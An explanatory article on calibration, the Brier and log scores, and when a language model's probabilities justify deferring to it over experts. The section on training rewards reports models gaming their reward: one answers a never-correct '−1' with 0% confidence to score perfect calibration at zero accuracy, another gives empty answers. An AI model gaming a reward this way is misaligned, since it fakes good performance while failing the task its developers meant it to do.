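# Proper scoring rules and conditional calibration as grounds for trusting AI judgment

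## Probabilities, expert consensus and what it means to defer

A forecaster is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its claims turn out to be true, so that about 80% of the claims it gives a probability of 80% are true. Meteorologists have judged rain forecasts this way for decades. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also give probabilities for their claims, and researchers now score them by the same standard. If a model's probabilities have matched the outcomes over thousands of questions, that seems to be a reason to trust the next one, and to treat a claim it gives 80% as 80% likely to be true.

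The argument is weaker for the claims where people would most like to use it. Suppose a panel of cardiologists gives a new drug a 25% chance of passing its final trial, and a model with an excellent record gives it 80%. Someone planning a hospital budget has to decide which forecast to believe. The model's record pools all its past claims, and on most of those the experts probably leaned the same way as the model.

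Pooling a model's claims can hide how it performs when experts disagree with it. Suppose a model gave 80% to each of 1,000 claims and 800 came true, so it was perfectly calibrated at that level. Experts also thought 950 of the claims likely, and 780 of those came true. They thought the other 50 unlikely, and 20 of those came true. When the experts disagreed with the model, then, its 80% claims came true only 40% of the time, and nobody could tell this from the overall figure. The budget planner needs to know whether real models have records like this, which is an empirical question.

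The question requires claims that can be resolved, meaning that a procedure fixed in advance will determine by some date whether each claim is true or false. An example is "By 31 December the trial will report fewer deaths in the treated group than in the control group." "The drug works" is too vague because it doesn't specify for whom or compared with what. The outcome y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and the stated probability p is the number between 0 and 1 that the forecaster commits to before learning y.

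It takes some care to ensure that a language model gives its probability before it has seen the answer, because the answer may be in its training text. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote the 200 multiple-choice questions in *Confidence Bench* from scratch and kept them private. One question is about the colour of a particular street kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. It has a definite answer, although almost nobody could know it, and a forecaster who never saw the kiosk should spread its probability over the options. Claims that never get an agreed outcome are harder to deal with.

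### Getting a probability out of a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The most direct way to measure its confidence in a claim is to ask whether the claim is true and read off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has probability 0.56 and "No" has 0.14, with the rest on other tokens, the model's probability for the claim is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.14), or 80%.

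This needs access to the model's internals, which the sellers of commercial models often don't provide, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out. The resulting number is also the probability that the text continues in a certain way, which can differ from the probability that the claim is true. For instance, an answer longer than one word can be worded in many ways, and the probability is split among them. Training on human ratings of answers, which developers use to make models helpful, can distort these probabilities further, according to earlier work that the *Confidence Bench* paper cites.

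Researchers can instead ask any model to state a probability. *Confidence Bench* asks for a letter from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100. The researchers ran 15 models through the questions three times each and averaged the squared difference between stated probability and outcome (the Brier score, where lower is better). Guessing at random and reporting 25% each time gives an expected score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing with 25% reported. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated probabilities were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. *Confidence Bench* acknowledges that a probability obtained by prompting may partly reflect the prompt's wording or the model's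 habit of following instructions, rather than any underlying uncertainty.

One can also estimate a probability without asking the model for a number, by asking it the same question many times with some randomness switched on and counting how often it gives the same answer. If 14 replies out of 20 agree, the estimate is 70%. Twenty replies take twenty times as much compute as one, and the estimate still has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. More importantly, agreement among replies measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that has picked up a popular misconception may well repeat it in all twenty.

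So the three methods can give three different numbers for one claim without any of them having malfunctioned. They measure how probable a piece of text is, what number the model writes when someone asks for one, and how stable its answer is. The stated number is itself a token that the model draws from a distribution, and Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, build a training method on this. They list the confidence levels that the model could write, from c_0 = 0 up to c_N = 1 in equal steps, take the probability q_k that it gives to writing each level c_k, and train on the loss

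$$L = q_0 (c_0 - y)^2 + q_1 (c_1 - y)^2 + \dots + q_N (c_N - y)^2$$

where y is 1 if the model's answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. Each number the model might have written contributes its squared error, weighted by how likely the model was to write it. The paper proves that the expected loss is smallest when the model puts all its weight on the level nearest to its true chance of being correct.

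On a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, this training cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 48 percentage points to 4, on new questions from the dataset used in training. On a Qwen model of similar size, the gap fell only from 63 points to 42, and on school mathematics it barely changed. These models are small, and the results may not carry over to large ones. Still, they suggest that stated confidence depends to a fair degree on training, and that a stated confidence of 90% can correspond to very different accuracy in different models.

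Li and colleagues define the "true chance of being correct" as the probability that the answer is right given the question, η(x) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = x). Nobody can observe this probability for a single question, only whether the model's answer was right or wrong. Some earlier methods substituted the model's average accuracy over a group of similar questions, but *ConfTuner* objects that this assumes the questions in the group are equivalent. The same objection applies to track records in general, because a track record is a group average, and applying it to one disputed claim assumes that the claim is like the others in the group. In *Confidence Bench*, calibration clearly differed between groups of questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling words from well-known books, and slightly underconfident on questions like the one about the kiosk.

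A smaller problem is that both papers measure the model's confidence in its own answer, whereas a comparison with experts needs its probability for a particular claim. For a yes-or-no question, 80% confidence in "No" means 20% for the claim. With four options, confidence in one answer doesn't determine the probability of another. If a model picks A as its most likely answer, at 40%, its probability for B, the answer the experts favour, could be anywhere from 0 to 40%, so one has to ask about B directly.

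### Turning expert opinion into a number

Experts rarely give a single probability for a claim. The easiest substitute is the share who agree with it in a survey, so if 70 out of 100 specialists say yes, the consensus is recorded as 70%. But this share doesn't measure how confident each specialist is. If all 100 think the claim is 70% likely to be true, they will all answer yes, and the recorded consensus will be 100%. If 70 are certain that it is true and 30 are certain that it is false, the recorded consensus will be 70%, a probability that none of them holds. The result also depends on whom the organisers counted as experts.

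Asking each expert for a probability and taking the median fixes the first problem, and a few extreme answers won't move the result much. But the median leaves out the spread of opinion and what evidence each expert has. Suppose five experts all start at 50%, and each then sees a different piece of evidence and moves to 70%. The median is 70%. If the five pieces are independent, someone who saw all of them should multiply the odds, (7/3)^5 ≈ 69 to 1, and end up near 99%. If the five experts had all read the same paper instead, the median would still be 70%, and that would be about right.

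A prediction market offers a third route. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the claim comes true, and a price of 63 cents serves as a probability of 63%. Traders have a reason to act on what they know, and the price moves as news arrives. But the price weights opinions by money, which need not belong to experts. Fees, thin trading and the cost of tying up cash also affect the price, though they have nothing to do with the claim. If a contract pays out in a year and a savings account pays 4%, a buyer who is certain of the claim still has no reason to offer more than about 96 cents.

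Each of these numbers also depends on the information available when it was produced. If a survey is two years old and the model has been given last month's trial results, the difference between their estimates may be due entirely to news since the survey. The estimates may not be independent either, since models are trained on what experts write, and experts and traders can consult models.

### Two definitions of disagreement

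We can define disagreement between the model's probability m for a claim and the experts' probability e in two ways. Under the first definition, they disagree when m and e fall on opposite sides of 50%. Under the second, they disagree when |m − e| exceeds a margin δ, say 20 percentage points. The disagreement set contains the claims that meet the chosen definition.

If experts give a claim a 95% probability and the model gives it 60%, they agree by the 50% rule because both probabilities are above 50%. They disagree badly by the margin rule because they are 35 points apart. The margin rule seems better if the claim is "this bridge will survive the winter", because a 5% risk of collapse and a 40% risk call for quite different behaviour. The 50% rule suits cases where only the verdict matters, but it also counts trivial differences, such as 52% against 48%, as disagreements.

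Analysts have to fix the margin before they see any outcomes, because otherwise they can try several and keep the one that makes the model or the experts look best. A fixed margin in percentage points also treats very different changes in odds as equal. Moving from 1% to 10% and moving from 45% to 54% are both 9-point differences, but the first multiplies the odds by 11 and the second by about 1.4.

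The measurement problems described earlier also determine which claims enter the set. Suppose every expert privately puts a claim at 70% and the model gives it 65%. The gap is 5 points when measured against the median forecast, but 35 points against the survey share, which is 100% here. Using the survey share would therefore record close agreement as a large disagreement. Noise in repeated sampling can also exaggerate a gap. With 20 samples, a claim whose true gap is 12 points will fairly often have a measured gap of more than 20 points.

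### Deferring, combining and reporting both

In the earlier drug example, the cardiologists' probability was 25% and the model's was 80%. Deferring to the model means adopting 80% as one's own probability. Deference doesn't require anyone to hold an opinion, though. If a clinic lets software decide which scans a radiologist looks at, it has deferred to the software on the scans the radiologist doesn't see.

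A reader can also combine the model's probability with the experts' to form a new one, for instance the weighted average p = wm + (1 − w)e, which gives 52.5% with equal weights. Deference is the extreme case in which one party gets all the weight. People often say that they "defer to the experts" or "trust the model" when they do something in between. The distinction matters because deferring needs much stronger support than combining. Combining is sensible if the model's number adds something to what the experts' number already provides. Deferring outright to the model requires that the experts' number make no further difference once the reader has the model's.

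The invented record from the beginning shows the gap between the two. Claims that the model put at 80% and the experts thought unlikely came true 40% of the time. Adopting the model's number would have been a serious mistake, and adopting an expert estimate of 25% would have been a smaller one. Only someone who checked how such disagreements had turned out before, and combined the two opinions accordingly, could have arrived at 40%.

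Reporting both numbers requires the least from the model and leaves the judgment to the reader. That is reasonable for a newspaper or a chatbot, but it doesn't much help the person with the budget, who still has to decide whether to plan for the drug.

### What developers tell their models to do

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, asks for calibrated uncertainty even where this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also wants Claude to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to", and it treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. But it asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because Claude talks with so many people that it could make opinion more uniform. Overall, this is closer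 to a policy of open disagreement than to one of deference, though it is largely left to Claude to judge what counts as a good reason.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. Under the new version, models should "be transparent about what they know and do not know", according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an earlier revision in August added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that objectivity remains one of the firmer defaults: users can explicitly ask for a particular slant, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. CNA's summary mentions no counterpart to Anthropic's clause about official bodies.

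Both documents describe aims. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and OpenAI, according to CNA, concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec. A user whose chatbot contradicts a health agency therefore can't treat either document as evidence that the chatbot's confidence is well founded, and has to look instead at how its past probabilities compared with what happened.

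## How the Brier and log scores reward honest probabilities

Comparing past probabilities with outcomes takes a rule that turns each pair into a number. The two most common rules are the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, and the log score. For a yes-or-no claim with stated probability p and outcome y, they are

$$\text{Brier} = (p - y)^2, \qquad \text{Log} = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if } y = 1 \\ -\ln(1-p) & \text{if } y = 0 \end{cases}$$

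Analysts average the Brier or log score over many claims, and lower is better. (Some papers flip the sign, though according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) most recent ones don't.) A forecaster who says 80% gets a Brier score of 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. The corresponding log scores are 0.22 and 1.61. The Brier score never exceeds 1, but the log score has no upper limit and is infinite when a forecaster gives probability 0 to something that then happens.

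Either rule would be of little use if forecasters could expect a better score by misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes a claim has probability b and states p. A scoring rule is proper if stating p = b gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other p gives a worse one, as Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023).

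### Why both scores are proper

For the Brier score, the forecaster expects (1 − p)² with probability b and p² with probability 1 − b. Multiplying out gives

$$b(1-p)^2 + (1-b)p^2 = b(1-b) + (p-b)^2$$

The forecaster's choice of p affects only the second term, which is zero when p = b and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 90% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

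The expected log score splits in the same way:

$$-b\ln p - (1-b)\ln(1-p) = H(b) + D(b\,\|\,p)$$

Here H(b) = −b ln b − (1 − b) ln(1 − b) is the entropy of the claim, and

$$D(b\,\|\,p) = b\ln\frac{b}{p} + (1-b)\ln\frac{1-b}{1-p}$$

is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p is from b. To see that D is never negative, use the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Then −D is at most b(p/b − 1) + (1 − b)((1 − p)/(1 − b) − 1), which is (p − b) + (b − p) = 0. Equality needs p = b, so the log score is strictly proper too.

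The algebra is the same if b is the true probability rather than the forecaster's belief. Either way, the expected score is the claim's unavoidable uncertainty plus a penalty for p's distance from b. Every proper score has this form, apart from some technical exceptions. Dimitriadis and colleagues give the general version, which Leonard Savage published in 1971. For a convex curve φ, the penalty is the height of the curve at b above its tangent at p, which is never negative because a convex curve never falls below its tangents. Choosing φ(t) = t² gives the Brier score, and φ(t) = t ln t + (1 − t) ln(1 − t) gives the log score.

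Accuracy, the share of claims on which the forecaster was on the right side of 50%, gives no incentive to report honest probabilities. Someone who believes 70% expects to be right 70% of the time whether they say 51%, 70% or 100%. Accuracy is therefore proper only in the weak sense, because an honest report has the same expected accuracy as an understated or exaggerated one on the same side of 50%.

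Suppose a rule gives a forecaster a score of p, the reported probability, when the claim is true and nothing when it is false. If the forecaster's actual probability is b, the expected score is bp, so the best report is always 100%. Subtracting p for a false claim doesn't fix this. The expected score becomes (2b − 1)p, so the best report is 100% whenever b is above one half and 0% whenever it is below. Pruss (2026), in *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules*, proves that any score for true claims that never falls as p rises can be made part of a proper rule by choosing a matching score for false claims. When the score for a true claim is p, his formula gives p + ln(1 − p) for a false one, up to a constant. That is −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%. Moving from 90% to 99% therefore adds 0.09 to the score if the claim is true and subtracts 2.2 if it is false.

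### Choosing a score means choosing which mistakes matter

Both scores are proper, so rewarding honesty is no reason to prefer one over the other. To see how they differ, suppose someone acts on a claim when its stated probability is at least t. Acting on a false claim brings a loss of t, and failing to act on a true one brings a loss of 1 − t. If b is the believed probability that the claim is true, the expected loss is (1 − b)t for acting and b(1 − t) for waiting, so acting is better exactly when b is above t. A threshold of 99% suits a decision where wrongly acting is 99 times as bad as wrongly holding back.

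Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, showed that every proper score is a weighted average of these costs over all thresholds. (*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea back to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966.) In symbols,

$$S(p,y) = \int_0^1 w(t)\,L_t(p,y)\,dt$$

where L_t is the cost at threshold t: t if the person acted and the claim was false, 1 − t if they held back and it was true, and 0 otherwise. The Brier score has w(t) = 2 at every threshold. The log score has w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at a threshold of 50%, about 100 at 99% and about 1,000 at 99.9%. Accuracy puts all its weight on 50%.

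*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checks the log-score version of this identity in a simulation of methods for combining forecasts. For a simple average of two forecasts, the avoidable losses added up over all thresholds came to 0.0891 bits per round, the same as the loss calculated directly from the log score.

The formula also lets an evaluator score a system that doesn't reveal its probabilities. L_t depends only on whether p is at least t, so *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) estimates proper scores from queries that show only whether p reaches a given threshold. The estimate is right on average but noisier than one computed from the probabilities themselves.

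This assumes, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) states explicitly, that the thresholds are the best ones for the costs. If a hospital uses a 50% treatment threshold out of habit when 10% would be best given its costs, it can't infer much from a good Brier score about how its patients will fare.

If one forecaster's average loss is lower than another's at every threshold, it does better on every proper score. Dimitriadis and colleagues found this when they compared forecasts of solar flares for 2016 and 2017, where the American agency NOAA beat the Korean Space Weather Agency at all thresholds. But the ranking of the Korean forecasts and those from Trinity College Dublin depended on the score. The Korean forecasts had a better Brier score (0.184 against 0.193) but a worse log score (infinite against 0.587). The log score was infinite because the Korean agency at least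 once gave probability zero to what then happened.

### A forecaster who is almost certain

Suppose two forecasters make the same 100 calls, and 97 turn out right. One gives each call a 99.9% chance of being right, and the other gives each 90%. The table also includes a third forecaster who gives each 97%, the best constant forecast in hindsight.

| Stated probability | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
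| 99.9% | 0.030 | 0.208 |
| 90% | 0.034 | 0.171 |
| 97% | 0.029 | 0.135 |

The 99.9% forecaster has the better Brier score, but the 90% forecaster has the better log score. The Brier penalty is the square of the distance from the recorded rate of 97%, and 99.9% is only 2.9 percentage points away, while 90% is 7 points away. In odds, 99.9% is much further off, at 999 to 1, compared with about 32 to 1 for the recorded rate and 9 to 1 for the 90% forecast. The log score's penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is therefore about twice as large for the 99.9% forecaster (0.073 against 0.037).

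The same result follows from comparing decisions at different thresholds. The two forecasts lead to different actions only if the threshold is between 90% and 99.9%. At 95%, someone who relies on the first forecaster acts all 100 times and loses 3 × 0.95 = 2.85 from the three false claims. Someone who relies on the second never acts and loses 97 × 0.05 = 4.85 from the missed opportunities. At 99%, the losses are 2.97 and 0.97, so the second forecaster is the better guide. The losses are equal at 97%. The Brier score gives more influence to the range from 90% to 97% because it is wider, while the log score gives more to the range above 97% because its weights there are so large.

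Now suppose the first forecaster is an AI model and it gives 99.9% to a claim most specialists reject. Changing every 99.9% to 97%, the best constant forecast, would have improved its Brier score by only 0.0008. But a reader who adopts the 99.9% expects one such claim in a thousand to fail, when three in a hundred have failed so far. A good Brier score is therefore weak evidence that near-certainty is justified, which matters most to a reader who would go against the specialists only if the model were almost sure to be right.

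The log score is more sensitive to this kind of overconfidence, but its result depends on very few claims. If the forecasters had made two errors instead of three, the 99.9% forecaster would have won on the log score too, scoring 0.139 against 0.149. Even 100 correct claims in a row wouldn't show that 99.9% confidence is justified, because a forecaster who is right 97% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting all 100 right. Ruling out an error rate above one in a thousand at the 95% confidence level takes about 3,000 such claims without an error.

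Many evaluators clip extreme probabilities, such as by replacing anything above 99% with 99%. This keeps the log score finite. In the example, it also cuts the first forecaster's log score from 0.208 to 0.148, which beats the second's 0.171. Any cap below about 99.6% reverses the ranking. A log score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the cap. With a 99% cap, a forecaster also has no reason to distinguish 99.5% from 99.99%.

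Whether the log score is too harsh without a cap is partly a question of values. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected in 1998 that it treats giving zero probability to something extremely improbable as "an unforgivable sin". He seems right about ranking weather services, since one careless zero shouldn't wipe out two years of good forecasts. His objection is less clearly right for a dissenter whose near-certainty is supposed to override everyone else, because a careless zero is the mistake to worry about in that case.

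### When the score becomes a training reward

Developers can also use a score as the reward when they train a model, and then it matters how well the score rewards effort as well as honesty. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) considers an expert who is paid for predicting a biased coin and can first flip it as often as they like, at a fixed cost per flip. Every proper score makes the expert report the resulting estimate honestly, but some make it worth flipping more often. When flips are cheap, the expert's typical error is proportional to an index that the paper derives for each score. With the scores scaled to pay the same on average, the index is about 0.260 for the log score and 0.279 for the Brier score, so the typical error is about 7% smaller under the log score.

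A language model also chooses which answer to give, which can be a reason to prefer the Brier score. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to give an answer and a confidence in it. The reward was 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the confidence. If an answer has a chance b of being right and the model reports b honestly, the expected reward is b − b(1 − b) = b². This increases with b, so the model maximises its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

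With the log score, the expected reward is b − H(b). It is zero at b = 0, falls until b is about 27%, and rises above zero again only at about 65%. An answer with a 50% chance of being right therefore has a lower expected reward than a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%. The paper proves that a large enough bonus for correctness prevents this whenever the score's penalty is bounded, as the Brier score's is, but that no finite bonus is enough for the unclipped log score.

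Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task. A 7-billion-parameter model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed it to answer "−1", which was never correct, with confidence 0. After training on 10,000 examples, the model trained with the Brier reward was right 34.4% of the time, and its calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.02. The model trained with the log reward answered "−1" almost every time. Its accuracy was 0%, but its Brier score and calibration error were both 0.00, the best possible.

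Damani and colleagues found no such collapse on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They trained on 20,000 examples, after removing none, one or both of the two relevant paragraphs from each. Training for correctness alone gave an accuracy of 63.0% and a calibration error of 0.37. The Brier reward gave 62.1% and 0.03, and the log reward gave 59.5% and 0.07. The researchers suggest that collapse depends on the data and model size. The toy prompt also pointed out the strategy that leads to collapse, which may have made it much easier to find.

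The bonus for correctness is essential even with the Brier score. When the researchers continued training their correctness-trained model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to nearly zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, which maximizes that reward.

*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the log score without training the model. The model first answers 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, stating its confidence in each answer, and is shown its log score each time. At 90% confidence it gains 55 points if right and loses 87 if wrong, and at 99% it gains 60 or loses 187. The transcript then goes into the prompt before each new question, with an instruction to think step by step. Across four models and three benchmarks, the average calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.130. Most of that drop came from the step-by-step instruction,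 which alone lowered the error to 0.166.

Fang and colleagues also compared the log score with a linear rule that adds the stated confidence minus 25% for a right answer and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one. Across two models, two benchmarks and five runs of each, the log score did better by only about 0.01 on average, in both calibration error and Brier score. They conclude that the choice of proper score hardly matters, but they wrongly describe the linear rule as strictly proper. If a model believes it has probability b of being right and states confidence p, its expected score is (2b − 1)(p − 0.25). A model that thinks it has a 60% chance of being right therefore maximizes its expected score by stating the highest confidence allowed.

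The experiment therefore compared a proper rule with an improper one, which makes the small difference more surprising. It didn't test the Brier score. A likely explanation for the small difference is that the transcript also contains the model's running accuracy and average confidence, with remarks such as "You are currently overconfident." The model can follow those remarks without working out which report would earn the most points.

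### A mean score depends on how hard the claims were

Even under a proper score, two forecasters' averages are comparable only if they faced equally difficult claims. A forecaster who knows that a claim has probability b still has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which varies widely with b. Where it rains on 2% of days, someone who says 2% every morning scores about 0.02 on average, knowing only how often it rains. Someone who knows the exact probability of each claim scores 0.24 on average if those probabilities are all 40% or 60%.

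A language model's Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are. In the *REHEARSE* experiments, OpenAI's o3-mini, answering without the transcript, scored 0.036 on school mathematics and 0.184 on a harder academic benchmark. Easy questions can hide poor calibration. Damani and colleagues trained a model only for correctness, and it stated between 85% and 100% confidence on everything. It looked well calibrated on a set of common-sense questions, where it was right about 90% of the time, but its average calibration error over six unfamiliar datasets was 0.46.

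Claims on which a model and the experts disagree are probably harder than most. If a model has a mean Brier score of 0.02 on 900 easy claims and 0.32 on 100 disputed ones, its overall mean is an impressive 0.05. But assigning a probability of 50% to every disputed claim would have scored 0.25 on those claims, which is better than the model's 0.32.

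## Splitting a score into calibration and resolution

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into calibration error, resolution (how well the forecaster separates true claims from false ones) and uncertainty. The uncertainty term depends only on the claims, so the split separates their difficulty from the quality of the forecasts.

To derive it, group the claims by stated probability. Suppose the forecaster gave probability P_k to a share w_k of all the claims, and a fraction f_k of those came true. The average Brier score within that group is

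$$f_k(1-P_k)^2 + (1-f_k)P_k^2 = (P_k - f_k)^2 + f_k(1-f_k)$$

This is the identity that showed the Brier score to be proper, with an observed frequency in place of a belief. Now average over the groups, and write ō for the share of all claims that came true. Because the f_k average out to ō, the average of f_k(1 − f_k) equals ō(1 − ō) minus the variance of the f_k, which gives

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (P_k - f_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (f_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

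Uncertainty is the score of someone who states the overall frequency ō for every claim. It is highest, at 0.25, when half the claims are true.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gets the same terms by scoring three forecasts: the original one, a corrected one that replaces each P_k with f_k, and the constant ō. Calibration error is the original's score minus the corrected one's, and resolution is the constant's score minus the corrected one's. These subtractions work for any score. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, had already proved that every strictly proper score splits this way, with calibration error and resolution never negative. For the log score, Kullback-Leibler divergences replace the squared distances and entropy replaces ō(1 − ō):

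$$\text{Log} = \sum_k w_k D(f_k\,\|\,P_k) - \sum_k w_k D(f_k\,\|\,\bar{o}) + H(\bar{o})$$

### Four forecasters

Suppose four forecasters judge the same 100 claims, of which 50 are true. A says 50% every time. B says 90% on 50 claims, of which 45 are true, and 10% on the other 50, of which 5 are true. C sorts the claims as B does but says 100% instead of 90% and 0% instead of 10%. D says 10% where B says 90%, and 90% where B says 10%. Uncertainty is 0.25 for all four.

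| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| B: 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| C: 100% or 0% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 | infinite |
| D: B reversed | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 2.08 |

Calibration alone is not enough reason to trust a model, though people often treat it as one. Forecaster A, which gives every claim 50%, is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who knew that half the claims were true could have produced its forecasts. As Bröcker points out, the overall frequency is always a reliable (that is, calibrated) forecast. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) uses the same contrast between a constant 50% and B's forecasts of 90% and 10% to show how much information a calibrated forecaster can throw away. Measured by the Brier score, that loss is 0.16, which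 is all of B's resolution.

C is miscalibrated and its log score is infinite, but it is much more useful than A. Someone who acts on a claim only when its probability is above some threshold between 10% and 90% will make the same decisions with C's forecasts as with B's. C harms only people who need near-certainty or who would act on a very small chance. D has the worst Brier score of the four, but a reader who knew about the reversal could recover B's forecasts by swapping the probabilities back.

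A perfectly calibrated forecaster's Brier score is uncertainty minus resolution, so it can't be worse than the score from always stating the overall frequency. At every decision threshold, taking the forecaster's numbers at face value is also at least as good, on average over the claims in the record, as knowing only the overall frequency. But a reader who has an expert forecast usually knows more than the overall frequency, and someone who already has B's numbers would do worse by switching to A's.

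A group in the decomposition can also mix claims that come true at different rates. The hypothetical model in section one assigned a probability of 80% to 1,000 claims. Experts agreed on 950 of them, of which 82% came true, and disagreed on the other 50, of which 40% came true. Separating the two kinds would have improved the model's Brier score by only about 0.008, because so few of the claims were disputed.

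### Correcting a known miscalibration

One reply is that miscalibration does little harm once people know about it. C's readers can treat 100% as 90% and 0% as 10%, and D's can swap the two numbers. Both groups then have B's forecasts and a Brier score of 0.09. This correction, called recalibration, replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed for it. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that no other adjustment based only on the stated probability has a better expected score. But recalibration can't add resolution, so it doesn't improve A's forecasts.

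It also assumes that a stated probability means the same thing on future claims as it did on past ones. Suppose D's reversal came from a programming error, and the developer fixes it. Readers who keep swapping the probabilities will then get a Brier score of 0.73 instead of 0.09.

A change in the mix of true and false claims can make the correction inaccurate, even if the forecaster still separates them equally well. In the example, B says 90% on nine out of ten true claims and one out of ten false ones. If it does the same on 100 new claims, only 10 of them true, it will say 90% on 9 true claims and 9 false ones, so only half the claims it rates at 90% will be true. Its Brier score will still be 0.09, but always saying 10% would give the same score. This matters for disputed claims because the share of them that are true may differ a lot from the share in the whole record.

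The *ConfTuner* experiments suggest that a correction can carry over unevenly to new questions. Li and colleagues changed the model itself instead of adjusting its numbers afterwards, but the problem is similar. The small Llama model's calibration error nearly disappeared on new questions from its training dataset. On datasets it hadn't trained on, the error fell from 0.19 to 0.04 for trivia, but only from 0.38 to 0.20 for TruthfulQA, whose questions commonly mislead people, and from 0.147 to 0.139 for StrategyQA, where the model has to work out the necessary reasoning steps for itself.

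A real forecaster like C appears in a study by Dimitriadis and colleagues of day-ahead rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, on 86 days in 2016. The European weather centre's ensemble, which runs its model 52 times and counts how many runs produce rain, had a Brier score of 0.266. Always stating the season's rain frequency would have scored better, at 0.244, although nobody knew that frequency in advance. The ensemble had a resolution of 0.044, but its calibration error was larger, at 0.066. A statistically corrected version cut the calibration error to 0.018 and scored 0.232. Its resolution was also lower, at 0.030, so it achieved only part of the improvement that the ensemble's resolution seemed to make possible.

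Some of that apparent potential may not be real. Correcting the ensemble perfectly in hindsight would have given a score of 0.200, but an analyst who fits a correction and tests it on the same 86 days is partly fitting noise. In the extreme case, every claim has a different stated probability, so each group contains one claim and its "observed frequency" is that claim's outcome. The corrected forecasts then score a perfect zero, which doesn't show how well the correction would work on the next claim. Analysts therefore need to fit the correction on one set of claims and test it on another.

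### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the stated probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, as B's do, while D's run downhill. If a model states many different probabilities, analysts usually sort them into bins, often ten of equal width, and plot one point per bin. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average distance between those points and the diagonal:

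$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here N is the total number of answers, n_m is the number in bin m, acc_m is the share of answers in that bin that were correct, and conf_m is the bin's average stated confidence. ECE doesn't square the distances, so C's ECE is 0.10, while its calibration error in the Brier score is 0.01.

ECE does not measure resolution. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence never indicates which answers are wrong. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high.

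ECE also depends on the bins. With a single bin, D's average stated probability and observed frequency are both 50%, so its ECE is zero. With two bins, it is 0.80. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that errors in opposite directions can also cancel within ordinary bins. Using too many bins inflates ECE. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 80% and each claim has its own bin, the gap is 0.2 for a true claim and 0.8 for a false one, so the expected ECE is 0.32.

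Even with a sensible number of bins, ECE is biased upward in small samples. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 200 claims, which fall evenly into ten bins of 20. In each bin, the observed frequency will differ from the stated probability by about 7 percentage points on average, purely by chance. The expected ECE is therefore about 0.07, although the true value is zero. With 20,000 claims it would be about 0.007.

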